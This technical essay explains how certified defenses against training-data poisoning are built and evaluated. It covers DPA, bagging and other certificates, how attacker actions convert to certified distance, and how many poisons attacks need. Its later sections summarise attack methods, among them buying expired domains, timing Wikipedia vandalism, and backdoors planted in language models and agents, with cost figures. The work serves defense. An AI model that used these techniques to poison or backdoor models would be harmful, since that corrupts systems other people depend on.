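# Evaluating certified data-poisoning defenses when the attacker does not fit the certificate's threat model

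## What a certified poisoning defense promises

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds, alters or removes training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. The model may make more mistakes overall, misclassify one chosen input, or carry a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that a particular pattern in the input (a trigger) sets off. Anyone who trains on web pages, user uploads or purchased labels takes data from strangers, so attackers often have an opportunity, and they may need to corrupt only a little data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which corrupting 0.01% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor, and others in which fewer than 100 poisoned samples degraded a model's outputs.

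A certified poisoning defense is a training method that comes with a poisoning certificate, a proven guarantee that no change to the training set within a stated bound can have a stated effect on the trained model. The bound is part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can change, by how much, and with what aim. The poisoning budget is the largest number of changes the threat model allows.

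### Why defenders turned to proofs

The evidence for older defenses comes from tests. For example, designers of sanitization defenses, which remove suspicious points from the data before training, test them by running known attacks. But the next attacker can study the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built three attacks that evade common anomaly detectors, including those based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on a set of IMDB film reviews. Many existing attacks, which took no account of defenses, failed against the same filters, so a designer who had tested only against those would have reported a success.

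In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) describe data poisoning attacks and defenses as a cat-and-mouse game and propose certified defenses to end it. Testing practice has improved little since. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses in *SoK* and found that researchers almost never tested against an attacker who knew about the defense. Over 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image datasets. New attacks also continue to appear. One, reported in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), survived 11 data-level defenses, including one in which another model paraphrased every training sample.

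A proof covers every possible change within the bound, so the defender doesn't need to guess the next attack. But the defender has to be right about the bound and everything else the proof assumes.

### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced DPA, the defense that most later work builds on. DPA belongs to the partition aggregation family, which *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes as the state of the art for certified defense against general poisoning. In general poisoning, the attacker may insert any samples and delete any existing ones. The budget counts the samples that are in either the clean or the poisoned training set but not both (the symmetric difference).

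The developer first chooses a number k and a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training sample into an integer. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. The integer's remainder after division by k determines which of k parts the sample goes to. The developer then trains one model, called a base model, on each part alone. To classify a new input, all k base models vote, and the ensemble returns the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class with the smaller index.

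The hash must assign each sample to a part based only on that sample's own value. Suppose a developer instead assigned samples by their position in a file, with the first going to part 1, the second to part 2, and so on. An attacker could then insert one sample at the top, which would move every other sample to the next part and change all k base models. With a hash, inserting or deleting one sample changes the contents of exactly one part. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to graphs, whose nodes and edges may depend on one another, and keeps the requirement that no item's value may affect which part another item goes to.

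The certificate follows from counting votes. Let n_A be the number of votes for the winning class A, and n_B the number for some rival B. If the training set changes by r items, at most r parts change. Training is deterministic (Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seeds), so each unchanged part produces the same base model and the same vote. At most r votes can therefore change. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned sample gives the attacker full control of the vote of the base model trained on it, so it doesn't analyze how base models react to poison.

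The most damaging thing to do with a vote is to take it from A and give it to B, which narrows the gap by two. A therefore still wins as long as n_A − r is at least n_B + r + t_B, where t_B is 1 if B would win a tie against A and 0 if it would not. Solving for r, and taking the rival that makes the result smallest, gives the certified radius of the input x:

radius(x) = ⌊ ( n_A − max over B ≠ A of ( n_B + t_B ) ) / 2 ⌋

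The half-brackets mean rounding down. The certified radius is the largest poisoning budget for which the proof rules out any change in the prediction on x.

If an ensemble of 50 base models casts 30 votes for "cat", 11 for "dog" and the other nine for several other classes, the gap is 19, and halving it and rounding down gives a radius of 9. If "dog" wins ties, the radius is (30 − 11 − 1) / 2, which is also 9. Nine well-placed poisons could change the vote to 21 to 20, which is still "cat", and a tenth could make it 20 to 21. The tie-break rule makes no difference when the gap is odd, but it can reduce the radius by one when the gap is even. For example, a vote of 30 to 10 has a radius of 10 if "cat" wins ties and 9 if "dog" does. A DPA radius can't exceed k/2, so even a unanimous vote of 50 models gives at most 25.

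This certificate is pointwise, meaning it covers one test input at a time, and a different input with a closer vote will have a smaller radius. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that aggregation also protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger would not fool a model trained without poisoned data. If the trigger alone fools a cleanly trained ensemble, DPA will preserve the wrong prediction.

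### Bagging and sanitization bounds

Bagging, an older ensemble method, also has a certificate. The developer draws a small random subsample of the training set, with replacement, trains a base model on it, and repeats this many times. The models then vote on each prediction. One poisoned sample can land in several subsamples and may corrupt several votes, but when the subsamples are small, most contain no poison. With 100 poisoned images among 60,000 and subsamples of 100 images, about 15% of the subsamples would contain a poisoned image. Jia and colleagues proved how large a poisoning budget the vote can withstand and showed that nobody can prove a larger one without further assumptions about the base models.

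The proof depends on the probabilities of the votes over all possible subsamples, which the developer has to estimate from the models actually trained (1,000 in the main experiments). The certificate therefore holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%, whereas DPA's holds with certainty. When the estimates cannot separate the top two classes, the system abstains, giving no prediction. Wang, Levine and Feizi's slides, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, place DPA and bagging at opposite ends of a family of defenses that differ in how much their base models' training sets overlap.

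A sanitization bound instead guarantees that if the model trains only on points that pass a given filter, its average loss cannot rise above a stated level, whatever poison the attacker adds. As Jia and colleagues point out, such a bound cannot certify that the prediction on any particular input stays the same, so the attacker may still get the one misclassification they wanted.

### Certified accuracy and the headline numbers

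Researchers summarise results over a whole test set with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a given budget. At a budget of zero it equals clean accuracy, the accuracy without an attack, and it falls as the budget grows. Certified accuracy is conservative because it assumes the attacker can use the full budget separately against each input. Jia and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisons for bagging on MNIST, so no single set of 100 poisons can push accuracy on that test set below 91.1%, apart from a small chance of estimation error.

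The other common summary is the median certified radius. Levine and Feizi define it as the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%, meaning half the test inputs are both classified correctly and certified at that budget. Their results for DPA on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) are below.

| Dataset and training images | Base models (k) | Median certified radius | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one base model |
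|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |

The defense does better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because digits are easy to classify. On MNIST, the combined vote of 3,000 models is usually correct even though each model is trained on about 20 images and is right only about half the time. On CIFAR-10, the median radius is 9 out of 50,000 images and clean accuracy is 70%, while an ordinary network trained on all the data gets well over 90%. Adding more base models raises the radius's upper limit of k/2 but leaves each model with less training data. With 250 models the median radius falls to 5, and with 1,000 there is no median radius because fewer than half the predictions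 are correct even before an attack.

Larger datasets have not removed this tension. Wang and Feizi applied DPA to a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They used between 3 and 16 base models, and even with 16, DPA can certify at most eight changes.

### The guarantee runs both ways

Published radii come from benchmark datasets that everyone assumes are clean, so they are naturally read as forecasts that an attacker with a budget of, say, nine could not change this answer by poisoning the clean set. A developer rarely starts with a set known to be clean. They have the data that arrived, some of which may already be poisoned, and nobody has seen the clean version.

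DPA's theorem covers this case as well. Levine and Feizi call one set clean and the other poisoned, but the proof doesn't use this distinction. It compares any two training sets by their symmetric difference, which is the same in either direction. So the developer can train on the observed data, count the votes and compute the radius from them. If the observed vote is 30 to 11, as before, and at most nine insertions and deletions separate the observed data from the unseen clean data, a DPA ensemble trained on the clean data would also have answered "cat". Ghitu and Wicker, who adapt the method to text generation, also stress that it does not assume a clean training set.

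This second reading is the useful one for someone assessing a deployed model, but it has limits. One limit is that an attack can shrink the radius the developer observes. Suppose the clean vote is 30 to 11 and the attacker places nine poisons as effectively as possible. The observed vote is then 21 to 20, and its radius is zero. The prediction has not changed, as the clean certificate guaranteed, but the developer sees only the second vote and cannot prove this. To guarantee an observed radius of at least r after an attack of size r, the developer needs a clean radius of 2r.

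A more serious limit is that the radius is no evidence of how many poisons there are. Suppose the attacker places 25 poisons and moves 25 votes from "cat" to "dog". The vote is now 36 for "dog" and 5 for "cat". If no other class has more than five votes, the developer computes a radius of 15 for the wrong answer. The certificate is still valid, because it covers only clean datasets within 15 changes of the observed one, and the true clean dataset is 25 changes away. A large radius on observed data is therefore reassuring only if the developer has independent reason to believe that the attacker stayed within it.

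A certificate also does not make a prediction correct. Rosenfeld (2020) writes of a certified prediction in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*: "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". This guarantee is useful in a loan or parole decision, where the worry is that somebody tampered with the data to force an outcome, but less useful where the worry is error. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, mainly about certificates for attacks at test time, that attacked inputs can have certificates too, so a user cannot tell from the existence of a certificate whether an attack has taken place. The example with 25 poisons shows the same problem in training data.

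### What an attack inside the bound can test

Attacking a certified defense accomplishes less than an evaluator might expect. The proof covers every way of adding nine poisons to the data behind the 30-to-11 vote, so if one of them changes the answer, the evaluator has found a mistake. The mistake is usually in the code or in a training run that departs from the procedure in the proof, and occasionally in the proof itself.

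Such mistakes do occur. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) attacked certificates for small changes to test inputs, whose proofs assume exact arithmetic even though computers round. By searching for inputs just inside the computed radius, the attack changed the predictions of random linear classifiers more than half the time, and those of a neural network on MNIST in up to 15% of cases. Both rates would be zero if the certificates were sound. These rates apply when ordinary floating-point software also measures the size of the change; under a stricter measure they were lower but still above zero. DPA is less exposed to this fault because its radius comes from whole numbers of votes.

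Published certificates can also contain mathematical errors. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that an earlier poisoning certificate, based on training with added noise, did not account for how the model's sensitivity grows with the number of poisoned samples. The paper corrects the calculation. It found the error by checking the derivation, which often takes less work than attacking the model.

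Results from attacks beyond the certified bound are useful for understanding the model but have almost no bearing on the certificate. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) used DPA as an ordinary defense on data with up to 40% poisoned samples. It found targeted misclassification below 1% for poisoning rates up to 15%, and 28% at a rate of 40%. A DPA radius cannot exceed half the number of parts, so it could cover 40% of the data only if the parts held barely more than one sample each.

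So the evaluator should run a few attacks inside the bound, as one would test any security software, and then spend most of the effort on whether the real attacker, training pipeline and deployment match what the proof assumes. For the ensemble with a radius of 9, the questions come in roughly this order:

1. What does each kind of change cost? Nine units of symmetric difference pay for nine insertions, but an altered image counts as a deletion plus an insertion.
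2. What is one poison? The proof counts data points, while the attacker may control a contributor's account or a whole web domain.
3. Do the base models share any data? DPA's semi-supervised variant, for example, shows every base model all the unlabelled images.
4. Does the pipeline start from a pretrained model, and does anyone have grounds to trust it?
5. Can the attacker influence the batch order, the training code, the hyperparameters or the randomness?
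6. If the defense is an outlier filter, did the developer fit the filter to data that the attacker had already touched?
7. Which test inputs have a radius too small to help, and who can force the system to abstain on them?
8. How many poisons do the best known attacks actually need, compared with the certified number?
9. Given the answers, what may the developer claim about this model, and against whom?

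## Converting insertions, deletions, modifications and label flips into certified distance

A certified radius is a distance between two training sets, and certificates define that distance differently. Before relying on a radius, an evaluator has to list what the attacker can do to the data and work out how much distance each action adds. The same attack can have a distance of 7 under one certificate and 4 under another, and a third may not cover it.

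### DPA: an altered point costs two

Under DPA's symmetric difference, an insertion or a deletion adds one to the distance, and a modification adds two because it is a deletion plus an insertion. An attack with i insertions, d deletions and m modifications therefore has a distance of i + d + 2m. The radius of 9 from the 30-to-11 vote covers nine insertions or nine deletions, but only four modifications, which have a distance of 8.

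Altering an image counts as a larger distance because it can affect two base models. DPA's hash depends on a sample's content, so an altered image may move to a different part. The old part then loses a sample, the new part gains one, and the base models trained on them may both change their votes. If the image stays in the same part, only one vote can change, but the attacker can choose an alteration that moves it.

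Levine and Feizi count a label flip as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, like any other modification. But their pixel-sum hash ignores the label, so a relabelled image stays in the same partition and can change only one vote. With that hash, the 30-to-11 vote withstands nine flips, although the general theorem guarantees only four. A developer whose hash includes the label can't claim the larger number, so the evaluator needs to check what the hash includes.

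Levine and Feizi treat the training data as a mathematical set, so a second copy of the same sample adds nothing. If the training code keeps duplicates, an attacker could change a base model by adding copies while the distance stays at zero. All copies of a sample go to the same part, which limits the damage, but the developer should still remove exact duplicates before training or count each duplicated sample as a change.

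### Bagging: a modification costs one

For bagging, Jia and colleagues define the distance between a clean set D and a poisoned set D′ as

max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|

or the size of the larger set minus the number of points the two sets share. This is the smallest number of modifications, deletions and insertions that turns one set into the other. An easier way to compute it is to count the points the clean set lost and the points it gained, and take the larger number. DPA's distance is the sum of the same two numbers.

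Suppose an attacker uploads three new images, gets two existing ones removed, and relabels another existing one. The dataset has lost three of its original points (two removed, one relabelled) and gained four (three uploaded, one relabelled). The bagging distance is 4 and the symmetric difference is 7.

Bagging measures distance as the larger of the number of insertions and the number of deletions, while DPA uses their sum, the symmetric difference. The larger number is at most the sum and at least half of it. A bagging radius of r therefore also covers any symmetric difference up to r, but a DPA radius of r covers bagging distances only up to r/2, rounded down, so a DPA radius of 9 converts to a bagging radius of 4.

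Bagging's radius also depends on which actions the attacker can take, and Jia and colleagues give a formula for each of the pure cases. Let n be the number of training points, s the number of points in each subsample, and g the gap between the winning class's share of the vote and the runner-up's. (In practice g is the lower confidence bound on the first share minus the upper bound on the second.) Leaving out some very small rounding terms, the radii are:

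- modifications only: ⌈ n (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/s)) − 1 ⌉
- deletions only: ⌈ n (1 − (1 − g)^(1/s)) − 1 ⌉
- insertions only: ⌈ n ((1 + g)^(1/s) − 1) − 1 ⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The paper uses n = 50,000 and s = 500 for CIFAR-10. If the winner has 70% of the vote and the runner-up 20%, the gap is 0.5. For modifications, 0.75^(1/500) is about 0.999425. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 50,000 gives 28.76, so the radius is 28. The same votes give a radius of 69 for deletions and 40 for insertions.

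These differences come from what each action does to the subsamples. A modification replaces a clean point with a poisoned one. In the worst case, every subsample that contains a modified point switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice the share of affected subsamples. The prediction is safe only while that share stays below g/2, here 25%. The share is 24.4% with 28 modifications and 25.2% with 29.

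A deletion removes subsamples that may have voted for the winner, but the attacker can't replace them. The remaining subsamples contain only clean points and vote as before, so the attacker has to remove a share equal to the whole gap g, which is 50%. An insertion adds subsamples that may all vote for the runner-up, but it doesn't change the split among the clean votes. The attacker then needs poison in a share g/(1 + g) of the new subsamples, which is a third.

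Modification is therefore the worst case. In Jia and colleagues' plots of certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the curve for modifications alone coincided with the curve for attackers who could combine insertions, deletions and modifications, so bagging's general radius is in effect its modification radius.

There is no fixed exchange rate between the three actions, as the formulas show when the gap changes:

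| Vote gap | Modifications only | Deletions only | Insertions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 69 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 229 | 64 |

In a close vote, one modification does about as much harm as two insertions or two deletions, much as in DPA. In a lopsided vote, an insertion is nearly as harmful as a modification, and deletions hardly matter.

A developer who wants to quote 40 instead of 28 needs evidence that the attacker can only insert. An append-only store of uploads might provide it, but not if users can edit their old uploads or an attacker can get other people's content removed by reporting it as abusive.

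### Certificates that count only label flips

Some certificates assume that the attacker can change only labels. This assumption could suit a company that takes its own photographs and pays contractors to label them. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) defines the distance as the number of labels on which two training sets differ.

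Their method starts from a thought experiment. Flip each training label at random with probability q, train a classifier on the result, and record its prediction for the test input. The final prediction is whichever answer wins over all possible random flips. An attacker who has changed a few labels has little influence on this vote, because the random flips largely hide the difference between the clean labels and the attacked ones. With two classes, if the winning answer has a share p of the vote, no attacker can change it with r flips as long as

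r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

Certifying even a modest number of flips requires a nearly unanimous vote. With q = 0.1, a radius of 10 requires the losing answer to have a share of roughly one part in 10¹⁶, which is too small to establish by training a sample of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. They calculate an upper bound on the losing share directly, so the certificate holds with certainty. They also derive a tighter bound that certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote.

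On CIFAR-10, half the test images were correctly classified and certified at 175 label flips. With a training set of 1,800 dog and fish images, 23 or fewer flips were enough to change over 99% of an undefended model's predictions, while the smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of test images at 23 flips.

SS-DPA, the semi-supervised variant of DPA, uses the same distance. It sorts the images without their labels and assigns each one to a part by its position in the sorted list. Flipping a label moves no image, so it affects one base model, and DPA's vote formula gives a radius in flips. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report a median radius of 392 flips with 1,000 parts. (Mohgaonkar and colleagues get larger radii from far fewer parts by working out how many flips each base model can withstand.)

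Changing the pixels of a training image adds nothing to this distance, because every label stays the same. The distance does not cover inserting an image either. In SS-DPA, a new image shifts the position of every image that sorts after it, so a single insertion can change all the base models. Both methods can also learn their image features from the unlabelled training images. Rosenfeld justifies this on the grounds that a label-flipping attack cannot modify the inputs, which is true of the assumed attacker, but the real one may be able to.

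Rosenfeld and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their defense also covers clean-label attacks, in which the attacker slightly perturbs images whose labels still look correct. They argue that changing an image until it no longer matches its label is equivalent to changing the label until it no longer matches the image. The proof doesn't support this, because it holds the images fixed and computes each label's weight from them. Altering one image can change the weights of all the labels, and the certificate doesn't account for that change at any number of label flips. An evaluator worried about clean-label attacks should treat the label-flip radius as no protection against them.

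### Certificates that measure the size of a change

The distances so far count points or labels, so a changed point counts the same whether the attacker alters one pixel or replaces the whole image. Other certificates cover only changes up to a given size. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calls attacks with such a size limit bounded, and attacks that inject arbitrary points unbounded.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, certify against backdoor patterns in the training images. If the attacker changes the features of image i by δᵢ, the distance is

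√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖² )

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change and the sum runs over the whole training set. The defense makes many copies of the training set, adds random Gaussian noise to the features in each, trains a classifier on each copy and takes a vote. The radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are bounds on the top two vote shares, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it comes to 1.28.

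A radius of 1.28 covers only a small amount of change. If turning one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1, a one-pixel trigger in r images adds up to a distance of √r, so the radius covers one such image but not two. Weber and colleagues note that one pixel can be enough for a working backdoor. Levine and Feizi put the largest certificate in *RAB* for a two-digit version of MNIST at 2 pixels, measured across all 13,007 training images. On the same scale, that would cover the one-pixel trigger in three images.

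The distance-based certificates do cover one attack that the counting certificates can't. An attacker with a total distance of 2 could alter every one of the 13,007 images by up to about 0.0175 each. Under DPA the same attack would have size 26,014, far beyond any possible radius. So although the distance-based certificates are often much weaker, an evaluator can't simply rank them below DPA.

Label flips add nothing to the certified distance in Weber and colleagues' guarantee, which compares the backdoored training set with one that has no trigger patterns but keeps the attacker's labels. An ordinary backdoor attack adds a pattern to some images and relabels them as the target class. The certificate can show that the pattern made no difference, but the wrong labels are in both datasets and may do harm on their own. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their system can still be vulnerable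 to label flipping. The guarantee also doesn't cover inserted images, because the proof compares two versions of the same list of images.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, apply a similar idea to clean-label attacks. They add noise to the training images, remove it with an off-the-shelf diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), and train a classifier on the cleaned images. They repeat this many times and take a vote among the classifiers. For CIFAR-10 they trained 10,000 models at about 15 seconds each. They measure distance by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the images, without squaring them first. This total is never smaller than the distance used in *RAB*, and it is much larger for an attack spread over many images.

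The difference matters for reading the attack experiments. In those that use Euclidean length, the attacker could change 500 CIFAR-10 images by at least 3.5 each. At 3.5 each, the changes total 1,750 as a plain sum, or about 78 as the square root of the summed squares. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models would support a radius of only about 3.2σ, and σ is at most 1 in these experiments. The defense stopped most of the attacks, but they were far larger than the changes it certifies against. The distance again does not cover label flips or inserted images, and Hong and colleagues say that the certificate does not hold when the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input.

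Levine and Feizi point out that the original sanitization bound assumes an attacker who only adds points, so its budget does not account for deleting or editing existing points.

### Converting an attack and comparing published radii

The table below gives the certified distance for common attacker actions. "Outside" means that the certificate offers no protection if the attacker takes the action even once.

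| Attacker's action | DPA | Bagging | Label-flip certificates | Feature-change certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a point | 1 | 1 | Outside | Outside |
| Delete a point | 1 | 1 | Outside | Outside |
| Insert one point and delete another | 2 | 1 | Outside | Outside |
| Flip one label | 2, or 1 if the hash ignores labels | 1 | 1 | Outside |
| Change one point's features, keeping its label | 2 | 1 | Outside | Size of the change |
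| Change r points' features by δ each, keeping their labels | 2r | r | Outside | √r × δ (*RAB*) or r × δ (diffusion denoising) |
| Change one point's features and its label | 2 | 1 | Outside | Outside |

Published comparisons often skip this conversion. Levine and Feizi write in a footnote that bagging's median certificate is smaller than DPA's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the two medians have different units. If bagging had a median radius of 6 on some dataset and DPA had 9, DPA would appear stronger, even though bagging would withstand six modifications and DPA only four.

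The same paper's results table lists a median of 9 for DPA on CIFAR-10 and 392 for SS-DPA. According to its caption, the first is a symmetric difference and the second a number of label flips, so the ratio of over 40 between them does not measure relative robustness. SS-DPA guarantees nothing against an attacker who can insert images. If the attacker can only flip labels, SS-DPA does have an advantage, but its size depends on the number of parts. With 50 parts each, DPA's median is 9 (which also means nine flips, because its hash ignores labels) and SS-DPA's is 25. SS-DPA's 392 can fairly be compared with the 175 of Rosenfeld and colleagues, since both count label flips on the same dataset.

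The confusion persists in recent work on language models. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 base models to call software tools, using 50,000 examples, and report a median radius of 249. They say this protects against an adversary who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. But their budget is a symmetric difference, so a radius of 249 covers only 124 modifications, or about 0.25%. The higher figure could be right if an edited example always stays in its original part, which depends on how the developer assigns examples to parts. Each part has 100 examples, and a hash of the content would almost never divide the data so evenly, so an evaluator should ask what the rule was and whether it also withstands insertions.

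Their radius is also defined differently from DPA's. It is the smallest budget with which an attack could succeed, whereas DPA's is the largest budget with which no attack can. The main theorem therefore covers budgets below 249, but a restatement in the appendix includes 249 itself, so the cautious reading is that budgets up to 248 are certified.

Even a careful conversion can mislead readers who forget which attacker it assumes. Jia and colleagues compared bagging with an older smoothing method that certifies against a number of altered features and labels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and one label, and a poisoned image may differ in all of them, so they divided the older method's radius by 785 and rounded down. A certificate for 784 altered values therefore becomes a certificate for zero images. At 50 poisoned images, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% on the two-digit version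 of MNIST and the older method had 0%. This is the right comparison for an attacker who can replace whole images. To cover 50 images, the older method would have had to certify 39,250 altered values, and the 0% does not measure how it would perform against an attacker who can change only a few pixels or labels.

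## Choosing what one poison is: data points, contributors, web domains or near-duplicates

A certified distance is useful only if the evaluator can say how many units an attacker could poison. So far, the counting unit has mostly been a single data point. But few attackers need proportionally more effort to poison more data points. Someone with a user account can upload a thousand images almost as easily as ten, and the owner of a website can publish as many pages as they like.

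A certificate still holds when the poisons are coordinated. DPA's proof already lets one adversary choose all the poisons together, so a radius of 9 covers nine poisoned pages whether they come from one website or nine. But a website's owner can easily add a tenth page and has no reason to stop at nine, so the certificate, though correct, may not cover the attack.

### What poisons cost on the web

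Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve new images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for expired domains on sale in ten such datasets and ranked them by images per dollar. An attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year or less. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, which has 408 million images and dates from 2021, and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller face dataset from 2014. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it even on the day of its release.

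For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. Each counts as an insertion, because the expired domain would otherwise have returned nothing. Certifying even a unanimous DPA vote against this $60 attack would take about 82,000 base models, two for every poison, each trained on about 5,000 images. The attacker needs far fewer than 41,000 poisons. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of the dataset and trained a model on the result. They made it misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials, and in a second experiment they got a chosen image labelled as unsafe in over 90% of trials.

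Carlini and colleagues' other attack costs no money. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and instead publishes snapshots, which it makes by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate when the snapshot will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and vandalise the article just before. Editors may soon revert the change, but it remains in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although they expect rate limits and address bans to keep a real attacker below that.

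Defenders can change these prices. After the disclosure, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes of their images, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed since collection. The check also rejects harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Some developers will therefore be tempted to leave the check off, so an evaluator should find out whether it was on when the training data was downloaded.

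### How many poisons an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poison when the dataset is larger. They pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of them on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, the usual recommendation. The other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

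The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the number of poisons needed.

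An evaluator should therefore state the budget as a number of documents. A certificate for "0.01% of the data" is a poor guide to how difficult an attack would be, because the number of documents in that percentage depends on the size of the dataset. The budget is also hard to certify, since a DPA radius of 250 documents requires at least 500 separately pretrained models.

The figure of 250 does not hold for all attacks. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder attack, which trains a model to download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer.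 With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was file paths naming a particular company, but on 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. That is about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. The attack still sometimes succeeded with about 500,000 poisoned tokens.

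Fine-tuning experiments also vary. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, and no run succeeded with fewer than 750. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered instead for their attack, which shifts a model's sentiment towards some person or country: 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. I would not treat either pattern as a general rule, so the evaluator should look up the count for the relevant attack.

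A filter multiplies the number of poisoned documents an attacker must submit by a fixed factor. *TARE* (2026) points out that an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through must submit 2,500 if the filter removes 90% of them, and 25,000 if it removes 99%. When each additional document costs almost nothing, neither filter does much to stop the attack.

### One domain and 250 parts

Suppose a developer runs DPA with 250 parts on a web dataset, and one domain in it has 1,000 pages. If the developer hashes each page separately, a page misses any given part with probability 249/250, and all 1,000 pages miss it with probability (249/250)^1000, or about 0.018. The expected number of parts that contain at least one of the domain's pages is

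250 × (1 − (249/250)^1000) ≈ 245

The owner of this one domain can therefore influence nearly every base model. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models has a radius of at most 125, and about 173 pages are enough to reach 125 parts if the pages land at random. An owner who knows the hash can reword each page until it lands in a new part, and then needs only 125 pages.

If the developer hashes the domain name instead, all 1,000 pages go to the same part, so their owner can affect only one base model. DPA's proof still holds with domains in place of samples, because a page's part depends only on its own domain name. Changing the contents of r domains therefore changes at most r parts and at most r votes. A vote of 30 to 11 now withstands any additions, deletions or edits to the pages of nine domains, whatever their size.

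One drawback of this protection is that the parts become unequal in size. If a dataset of 250,000 pages is split into 250 parts, a domain with 50,000 pages fills one part, and the other 249 average about 800 pages each. The developer can cap the number of pages per domain, as long as the rule for choosing which pages to keep depends only on that domain.

Hashing domains instead of pages also means that each base model learns from fewer sources. It sees only about one domain in 250, rather than a cross-section of the whole web collection. If only 20 domains discuss some rare disease, at most 20 base models train on text about it, and the rest vote without relevant training data. This makes the votes closer and shrinks the radii. With 500 domains in total, about 34 of the 250 parts would be empty.

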